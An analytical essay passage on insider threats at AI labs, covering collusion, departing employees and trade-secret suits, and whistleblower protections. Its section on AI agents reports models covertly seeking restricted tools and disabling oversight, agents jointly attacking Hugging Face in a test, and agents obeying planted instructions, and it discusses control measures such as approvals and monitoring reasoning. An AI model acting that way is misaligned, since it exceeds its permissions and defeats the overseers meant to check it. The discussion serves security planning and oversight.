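One argument against planning for collusion is that no public case shows two employees of an AI lab stealing together. Prosecutors have not charged an accomplice in either the Ding or the Alfozan case. A lab that still lets an engineer copy its weights alone should fix that first. Some conspiracies, such as one involving the entire security team, would also defeat any reasonable system.

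Experience in other industries is less reassuring. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were probably also responsible for the other thefts, in which nobody noticed the material was gone. They add that insiders commit a large share of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites.

These findings show that insiders matter, but not how often they work together. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium alone, whereas the thieves who took naval fuel in 1993 had help from a guard, and both cases fit the description. A clearer example of collusion comes from 1998, when Russia's security service said it had stopped a group of employees in the Chelyabinsk region from stealing 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material, more than twelve times what Smirnov took.

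A lack of known cases can also make managers overconfident. In *Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe cognitive and organisational biases that make organisations downplay the danger from their own staff. An AI lab may be especially prone to this if its employees joined because they believe in its mission, since suspecting two colleagues of conspiring would seem absurd as well as unpleasant.

The main reason for caution about two-person access and much stricter separation between teams is that they can hinder research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place both measures at their fourth level, where they expect security to change how a company operates. A researcher who needs a second person's approval to read another team's results may decide not to ask. If she drops an experiment as a result, nobody will record that security was the reason.

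The best compromise is probably to plan for two colluding insiders only where the loss would be severe and permanent, as with the weights of the most capable models and the controls that protect them. Elsewhere, a lab could plan for one insider working with outsiders, who can recruit an employee through bribery or coercion. Collusion would also become a greater concern as a lab improved its other defences, because once no single employee can take the weights, an adversary has a reason to recruit two.

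### AI agents with staff permissions

Labs also give permissions to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing code or running experiments with little supervision. An agent may be able to read repositories, start training runs and approve changes, much as an employee can. Whether it is an insider depends on the definition. The IAEA's definition refers to "an individual", which in ordinary usage means a person, while Martin and Mercer's covers any trusted entity.

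In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that US government agencies should treat models with authorised access as possible insider threats. They point out that most existing insider programmes refer to people and so may not cover an AI model that leaks a document or sabotages a system. In research settings, models have covertly tried to gain access to restricted tools and disable the systems overseeing them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way in actual use.

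They also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes too far. The harm may be the same, but a lab can test a model thousands of times before giving it access and record everything it does afterwards, which it cannot do with an engineer. The lab can also threaten an engineer with prison, while, as Martin and Mercer note, it is unclear whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable.

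For deciding what to protect, a lab should count an agent as an insider, because its permissions can cause the same damage as an employee's. Assigning blame requires more care:

- If an engineer orders an agent to copy the weights and it obeys, the engineer is the insider adversary and the agent is his tool.
- If an outsider plants instructions that the agent follows, the agent's position resembles that of an unwitting insider.
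- If the agent acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, it resembles an insider adversary, although people disagree about whether an AI system can have malicious intent.

An AI agent that only follows orders can do an accomplice's job, though "accomplice" is a misleading word for it. A researcher who does not know how to move a large model between data centres would once have needed an engineer's help. If an agent has the engineer's permissions and follows her instructions, she no longer has to approach anyone who might report her. As with coding assistants, a lab can prevent this by giving the agent no more access than the person using it has.

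The IAEA recommends that an operator let people it has not vetted into sensitive areas only with an escort who knows what they are allowed to do. A person who approves an AI agent's actions has a similar role, but an agent may take hundreds of actions an hour. If the person cannot follow them, the lab should restrict the agent to actions that would do little harm.

Agents also affect the two-person rule when one acts as the second approver. Two copies of the same model are even less independent than two friends, since an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. That should help, although models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes.

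In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a test, which showed that AI agents can cooperate on a harmful act that nobody asked them to commit. A lab that requires two approvals should therefore count all copies of a model as one approver, and for the most sensitive actions, a person should give the other approval.

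## What kind of insider is a departing employee?

An employee who changes jobs can take a lab's secrets to a competitor without conspiring with anyone. Most people who leave do nothing wrong, but some copy files first, and others answer questions at the new company that they shouldn't. What a departing employee can do also changes within weeks, as the old lab closes their accounts and the new employer starts expecting results.

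### From the first offer to the next job

The table shows how a researcher's illustrative scores would change.

| Stage | Access | Authority | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering an offer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Working out notice | 1, if the lab restricts the account | 0 | 3 |
| After the last day | 0, if the lab has closed every route in | 0 | 3 |
| Two years into the next job | 0 | 0 | Perhaps 1, as methods become public or out of date |

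Files are most at risk in the first stage, when the researcher may have a reason to take something and the lab doesn't know it. Linwei Ding did most of his copying more than seven months before he resigned from Google. So when someone gives notice, a lab should review at least the past year of their downloads as well as monitor new ones.

A notice period gives the lab time to reduce a leaver's access while they hand over work, but most employees in California can resign without notice. A rule that closes accounts within an hour of every resignation can also backfire, because people who want to keep something will learn to collect it before they resign.

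A lab can't take back a departing employee's knowledge, but it can end their access in a day if it finds every form of it, including the laptop at home and any forgotten shared folder. Their authority ends with the job, although former colleagues may still trust them and answer their questions.

### Why RAND's experts worry about former employees

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the weakest adversaries could feasibly obtain an algorithmic insight in several ways, including through former employees, exposed credentials and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these methods succeed mainly because of human and process failures at the lab, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

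That is plausible, because a competitor doesn't have to break into anything to ask a new colleague how their last team trained its models. The former employee supplies the expertise that the attacker lacks. But the only example in the study's entry on former employees appears to be Ding, who copied his files while he still worked at Google, so his case is better evidence about people who are planning to leave than about what they disclose afterwards.

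The study also warns that former employees may not recognise which of their knowledge is proprietary. A researcher who has set up training runs the same way for three years may think everyone does it that way. His confidentiality agreement won't help much if he can't tell what it covers.

The RAND framework calls for a formal exit procedure at its second level of protection. The lab promptly ends the departing employee's digital and physical access, recovers devices, confirms that he has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds him of his continuing obligations. The third level's separate confidentiality agreements could make this reminder more useful, because the lab could go through the compartments one by one instead of telling him to keep "confidential information" secret.

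### How many people move

Labs don't publish how many employees they lose to one another. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These estimates aren't based on payroll records, and part of the imbalance may reflect OpenAI's larger staff.

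If the OpenAI figure is roughly right, a lab that hired 300 people in one year would lose about 100 of them within two years. Not all of those 100 would join competitors or know anything valuable, but the lab would still have to deal with far more departing employees than thieves.

The largest movement described in recent court filings is from Apple to OpenAI, which is developing consumer devices. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple says that more than 400 of its former employees now work there, according to Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* OpenAI also puts the number at 400. Apple isn't a frontier AI developer, so the figure is weak evidence about movement between labs, but it can be used to estimate the share of departing employees who are accused of wrongdoing. Apple has sued two former employees, and Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI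 Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that it suspects at least 11 others of keeping or using its information. If Apple proved its accusations against all 13, they would make up about 3 per cent of those who moved. The true share could be higher if Apple has missed some people, or lower if the accusations fail.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had broad access to its most sensitive technology. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI alleges that he copied confidential information about its chatbot, Grok, to personal devices on 25 July 2025. He resigned days later to take a job at OpenAI.

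xAI sued Li in August and accused him of stealing its "entire code base". At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer was concerned that parts of the order could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. When the court granted the order, it found xAI likely to succeed in its trade secret claim against Li, according to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A judge makes such a finding early and on limited evidence, so it carries more weight than an allegation but much less than a verdict.

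In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other secrets there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her as saying that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent".

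The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI claimed OpenAI wanted secrets about reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that she could not infer from this that OpenAI had pressed Li to leak anything confidential. OpenAI has said that Li never worked for it.

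Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. The case ended before a trial, so nobody tested the evidence about what Li had said.

The two lawsuits show why an assessor should consider the departing employee's conduct separately from the new employer's. If Li copied the files as xAI alleges, he was an active non-violent insider, regardless of what OpenAI knew. The case would involve collusion only if OpenAI knowingly took part, and Lin found that xAI had not alleged enough to support that.

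Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have struggled to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how a company could show that a particular stolen file or method had influenced a frontier model. A finished model may show no sign of the technique that improved its training, whereas an engineer can take apart a rival's phone and recognise a component. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore deter a departing employee more from copying files, which leaves records, than from explaining a method to his new team.

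### Apple and OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026. The dispute is about devices, not AI models, but the accusations cover every stage of an employee's departure.

Tang Tan worked at Apple for 24 years and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he sent himself information about suppliers before he left, and later asked Apple employees to bring "actual parts" to job interviews at OpenAI. It also accuses him of advising recruits to delay telling Apple about their plans "so they can stay at Apple as long as they can", according to Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* (2026). Such advice would prolong the period when a departing employee still has full access and the employer suspects nothing.

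The allegations against Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who spent eight years at Apple, mostly concern the period after he left. Apple says he kept a company laptop and discovered that a flaw in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (JURIST, 2026) reports the allegation that he then downloaded dozens of files, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages. Anadolu Agency adds that he allegedly told a former colleague how to copy files without alerting Apple's security systems. If the colleague, who was still at Apple, knowingly went along with it, that would be collusion, with Liu supplying knowledge and the colleague supplying access.

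OpenAI and both men deny the accusations. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which Apple employees asked Liu to help them find files after his last day, 22 January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires back at Apple's trade secret lawsuit with chat logs* reports that five days after he left, one asked him for a technical assessment and told him "you are the best. Even if you don't work here anymore". Although the messages don't explain the alleged downloads, they show that his former colleagues still treated him as part of the team, and someone in that position can easily reach or reveal things he shouldn't.

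OpenAI also argues that Apple has not shown that anyone took confidential information, and blames Apple's exit procedures for Liu's access to Apple's files, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple's allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*. The companies disagree about who was at fault, but both describe problems with Liu's departure.

No court has ruled that OpenAI stole anything. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on a temporary ban. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to collect copies of the data on 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since said that OpenAI was ordered to stop using its information, but OpenAI made the promise voluntarily, although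 Davila can enforce it.

### The employee who went back

Hours before that hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation of its own. It said that on 2 June 2026, his last day at the company, an employee had sent his personal accounts over 100 confidential files on a device it had not yet released, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). OpenAI said the man had left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple, and that he had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives.

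Apple replied that its internal review had found no evidence for the claims. Its lawyers said they had found no OpenAI files in the places where he stored his work, and that the phone numbers OpenAI had identified did not match the one he used at Apple. He could still have sent the files to himself without putting them on Apple's systems.

On 27 November OpenAI filed formal counterclaims, accusing Apple of stealing trade secrets through the returning employee. WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026) reports that this filing mentions dozens of documents sent to his personal phone numbers, whereas the October filing mentioned more than 100 files. The two figures may refer to different things. In the new filing, OpenAI also dates the presentation to July and says Apple asked for it.

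OpenAI now suggests that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place", as Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports. If so, he was an insider adversary from his first day. It would be candidate placement only if somebody had sent him, and Apple denies using him to obtain confidential information. A less dramatic explanation is that he decided to take the files when he decided to leave, which is when most of the other alleged copying happened.

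### Where skill ends and a trade secret begins

Under US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it isn't generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It can be an algorithm, source code or a manufacturing method, as Business Standard's *Apple sues OpenAI over 'trade secrets'* explains. An employee's general skill and experience belong to the employee, even if they acquired all of it at the lab's expense.

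An engineer who has learned to diagnose crashed training runs can take that skill to any employer. The exact data mixture a lab used for an unreleased model is probably a trade secret, whether he takes it in a file or remembers it. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. It can qualify as a trade secret, but a researcher can't forget that an idea failed, and an order not to benefit from that knowledge might require him to repeat experiments he knows will fail.

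The owner also has to say what the secret is. In the Apple case, Davila found Apple's definition of "Apple Originated Information" amorphous and told the company to narrow it if it wanted to pursue that part of its request, according to *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). An AI lab that has never written down which of its methods are secret could have the same difficulty in court, and it would have given its departing employees little guidance.

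Most frontier labs in the United States are in California, which has banned non-compete agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as for owners who sell a business. A lab there generally can't stop a researcher from joining its closest rival. In *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (Reuters, 2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that it would be a problem if they took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

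Courts in some other states accept a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which holds that a person can't do the new job without drawing on the old employer's secrets. In a 2010 case under Pennsylvania law, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a bakery executive from joining a competitor. He was one of seven people who knew how to make Thomas' English Muffins, and he kept attending confidential meetings for months after accepting the competitor's offer. California doesn't recognise the doctrine, as OpenAI's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) argued in the xAI case. A lab there generally needs evidence that a departing employee has taken, disclosed or used a secret, or threatens to, because knowing one isn't enough.

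### Which category fits

Whether someone broke trade secret law depends on what information they took and how. Their insider category also depends on what they intended, so the legal judgment and the category don't always match. The table applies the categories to the most common situations.

| What the leaver does | Category |
|---|---|
| Copies confidential files before leaving, to use elsewhere | Active non-violent insider |
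| Uses an account that the lab forgot to close | Active non-violent conduct, by someone who may no longer count as an insider |
| Knowingly answers a new employer's questions about a secret method | Resembles a passive insider |
| Reveals a secret without realising it to someone who is fishing for it | Resembles an unwitting insider |
| Reveals a secret by mistake when nobody is seeking it | None |
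| Uses general skill or published knowledge | None |

Former employees are insiders under NPSA's definition but not the IAEA's. NPSA's is more useful here because a lab that removed people from its insider programme on their last day would stop considering the risk they pose while their knowledge was still at its most valuable.

Passive conduct is also harder to deter after an employee has left. The old lab can't dismiss him or see into a competitor's meetings, and the colleagues who hear the secret have little reason to report it. Only the law, his conscience and whatever rules the new employer enforces can still deter him.

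The new employer is therefore better placed than the old one to prevent the disclosure. The new employer can tell candidates not to bring documents, stop interviewers from asking about unreleased work, and keep a recruit off the project most similar to his old one for a few months. It has a selfish reason to take these steps, since a stolen file on its systems could lead to years of litigation. But it also gains from what recruits know, so it may be tempted to enforce such rules loosely.

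Some ways of monitoring departing employees create new problems. OpenAI says Apple encourages employees to work on personal devices and accounts, makes it hard to separate work from personal data when they leave, and then uses its continuing access to "monitor and ensnare" them. Apple denies the counterclaims. Whatever the court decides, a lab would do better to keep work off personal accounts from the start. It would then have less to recover when someone leaves, and no reason to look at their private messages.

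### Is free movement worth the loss?

The strongest argument for letting researchers change employers is that the industry depends on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and all eight authors of the paper that introduced the transformer eventually left Google. Lemley credits California's law with part of Silicon Valley's growth. The freedom to move also protects employees, because a researcher who objects to a lab's conduct can resign and still work in the field.

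Non-compete agreements make employees less likely to change employers. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) studied inventors with patents and found that those in Michigan then changed employers less often than those in comparable states, and that the effect was greatest for inventors with narrow specialities. Many AI researchers also have narrow specialities, so a ban on joining competitors might leave them with almost nowhere else to work.

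The harm from an employee's departure depends on where they go. When a researcher moves between two American labs, the first may lose an advantage worth millions of dollars, but the public may lose nothing and could benefit from the competition. A move to a company that works for a hostile government, or to one that would use a dangerous technique carelessly, could harm the public. California's ban on noncompete agreements applies whichever employer the researcher joins. Governments have narrower tools for the dangerous cases, such as export controls, which can cover technical knowledge as well as goods.

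A lab could also pay departing employees to wait before joining a rival. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-compete agreements of up to a year while continuing to pay them. British courts can enforce such agreements if they are reasonable. Paid waiting periods suit AI better than most industries because many insights lose their value quickly. Suppose 100 researchers a year leave a lab that pays each of them $1 million. Six months of paid leave for all of them would cost $50 million, but limiting it to the ten who know the most valuable unreleased methods would cost $5 million. By comparison, one leaked technique might save a rival $20 million on a large training run.

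A lab in California could offer to keep a departing researcher on the payroll for six months without access to anything sensitive, but the arrangement would have to be voluntary. He could refuse and start at a competitor the next day. The researchers most eager to use what they know would probably refuse most often.

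## Are leakers and whistleblowers insider threats?

Some employees disclose a lab's information because they think the lab is doing something dangerous. They may warn a regulator, confide in an outside safety researcher or send a document to a journalist. These disclosures can look to the lab like passive insider conduct, because someone with authorised access has given information to an outsider and taken no other action.

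### Does a warning count as a malicious act?

A passive insider, in the IAEA's sense, helps someone else commit a malicious act. A nuclear engineer who tells a saboteur that an emergency pump doesn't work is a passive insider, but one who tells a safety inspector the same thing is not, even if his manager ordered him to keep quiet.

The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection define a malicious act as unauthorised removal or sabotage, or an attempt at either. This definition excludes some nuclear whistleblowing, since an engineer who tells a newspaper about a faulty pump removes no uranium and damages no equipment. It would protect AI whistleblowers much less, because most of what a lab guards is information and its security team could describe almost any leak as unauthorised removal.

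An employee's purpose also matters, but on its own it is a poor guide to whether he is an insider threat. Rodney Wilkinson believed in the cause for which he bombed the Koeberg plant. An employee bitter about a missed promotion may still be right that a model is unsafe. A sincere whistleblower can also be an unwitting insider, if the "journalist" he trusts works for a foreign intelligence service.

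### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI's first statement, in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which the company's research leaders denied that the three were fired for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also told NPR that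 the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say what the sensitive information was.

The fullest account of the investigation is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers had used this written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

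Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the article's source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR had hired him as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

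In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source and said the article had undermined their work to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that humans cannot monitor. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he tried to follow the policies as they stood. They also said Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

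Wang said OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which makes its reason for dismissing her harder to understand.

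Both sides agree that Signal was one of the channels. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three gave Greenblatt a company secret, or identified who spoke to The Information. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared and with whom (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply appears to be public.

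On this evidence, it would be wrong to call any of the three an insider adversary. Using an unapproved app may break a rule, but it is not a malicious act. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of helping a competitor or a foreign government, though it may have evidence it has not released. An employer in California can usually dismiss someone without proving anything, unless the employee sues. In the Alfozan case, by contrast, prosecutors will have to present their evidence about the hidden recorder in court.

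### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the exit agreements

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that most of what has since emerged about the case is Aschenbrenner's own account. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety and security for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He said OpenAI objected to a passage about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

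Aschenbrenner had also sent some board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or most important algorithmic secrets. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI punished someone for warning it about insider threats and espionage.

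A month after the dismissal, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

A former employee who says publicly that his old lab neglects safety has not revealed its training methods or weaknesses in its defences, so he fits none of the insider categories. He might still have broken a non-disparagement agreement, which protects a company's reputation rather than its secrets. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to stop using these agreements to block criticism about risks,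 and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

### What the law protects

Many legal protections for whistleblowers depend on whom they tell. The table compares two laws that apply to AI developers with a bill in the US Congress.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they can tell | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the same duties who can investigate or correct the problem | Most other employees, contractors, and disclosure to journalists or outside safety groups |
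| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, and managers | Disclosure to journalists or outside safety groups |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Dangers that break no EU law |

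SB 53 protects employees of frontier model developers who report concerns, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

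*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed which employees it protects. An infrastructure engineer who discovers that a colleague has switched off a safety monitor may get no protection from SB 53 if the engineer's job doesn't include managing such risks. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking, and it has an exception for trade secrets. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it asked the state to strengthen it.

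California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can at least act on what employees report. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The federal bill would also protect employees who report a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, such as too many people being able to copy the weights. This would help people in the position that Aschenbrenner describes. Employees could complain of retaliation to the Department of Labor and later to a federal court, and their employer could not make them sign away these rights.

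Only the EU rules protect some disclosures to the public. A whistleblower can go to a journalist if he has already reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months. He can go directly to the public if he reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would not deal with the problem. It is less clear how far these rules would protect a researcher employed in San Francisco.

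A separate US law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to reporters.

The October dismissals would be a difficult test for SB 53. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed it fired him for these warnings. Warnings to his managers could count as protected reports if he reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic. His conversations with METR would not, because METR is not a government authority. If he proved that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would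 have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

### Why labs restrict outside contact

A security officer who sees that an employee has an encrypted chat with an outsider cannot tell whether it contains a safety concern or a training method. If the messages have disappeared, he cannot find out later either. An exemption for conversations about safety would be easy to abuse, since a paid informant could claim that his were about safety. An applicant planted by an outside group might even prefer a safety job, because safety researchers have good reasons to talk to outsiders.

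Labs also worry about leaks from outsiders who have no bad intentions. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told employees to share information with METR. The company excluded some subjects, including model architectures, because it thought the risk of leaks was too high.

These are good reasons to control how employees share secrets, but they don't justify treating everyone who breaks the rules as a spy. A lab can warn or retrain an employee for using the wrong app. If it calls him an insider threat, his colleagues may conclude that his real offence was talking about safety. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff, but the fear he describes is plausible.

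Such fear could be harmful. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An employee who then took the warning to an outside researcher might have been fired for leaking, even though he would have been right.

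Employees will also be less willing to report a colleague's odd downloads to the security team if they think that team searches the phones of people who disagree with management.

### Approved channels and their limits

A lab can reduce the need for unapproved channels by providing approved ones. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This partly answers the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and that Transluce can speak only to approved researchers.

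Employees who are not on the approved list can still contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report. That makes the channel almost useless for employees with complaints about their own managers. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

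According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should prevent false rumours from reaching the public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

Excluding certain subjects, as Anthropic does, seems better than excluding certain people. An employee then knows in advance what he must not discuss, and his manager can't stop a complaint by leaving him off a list. This approach would work only if the excluded subjects were narrow. A ban on discussing architectures could prevent an employee from explaining why a new model is hard to monitor.

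### A test for disclosures

A lab could judge a disclosure by asking three questions:

- Recipient: Can this person do something about the problem, and will they protect the information? A regulator or board member usually can, while a competitor has an obvious reason to misuse it.
- Content: Does the information describe a danger or wrongdoing, or does it give someone the means to copy a model or break into the lab?
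- Proportion: Did the employee disclose only what the warning needed, and did he try a more private channel first or have a good reason not to?

The test leaves out motive because people often have several motives and can lie about them. Whether the recipient was appropriate should depend on what the employee knew or could reasonably have checked. An employee who knowingly sends a complete training recipe to a rival fails all three parts of the test, even if he says he did it for safety. One who sends a journalist the lab's entire codebase to prove that a single safety check is missing may have a real concern, but he fails on proportion because he disclosed far more than he needed to prove it.

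Aschenbrenner's memo to the board clearly does not make him an insider threat. The board could order better security and was entitled to know about weaknesses, and he did not need to tell anyone outside the company. The case of his brainstorming document is less clear, because the three researchers who received it could offer advice but had no power over OpenAI. If his account is accurate, the document contained little that a competitor could use, he had limited both the details and the number of readers, and sharing it was a breach of policy at most. If it revealed unreleased technical plans, sharing it was more than a breach of policy.

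The test gives no clear result for the leak to The Information. The public has an interest in knowing that a powerful new model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused" but said he too was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. However, competitors could also read the article, and part of what warned the public may have shown them which technique to try. The source could perhaps have described the danger without revealing the technique, but OpenAI could have denied a vague warning more easily.

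Outside safety researchers are also hard to classify as recipients. Greenblatt was helping METR with an investigation that OpenAI had approved, but he was also campaigning for companies to keep their models' reasoning visible. Korbak could have messaged him both as part of his job and outside it, in the same chat. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which might make him a more acceptable recipient now.

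Disappearing messages make the test harder to apply. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice", and they protect a conversation if somebody steals a phone. But they also destroy evidence that could show an employee shared nothing secret. An approved app that kept encrypted records, which only an independent reviewer could open, would protect both the lab and the employee.

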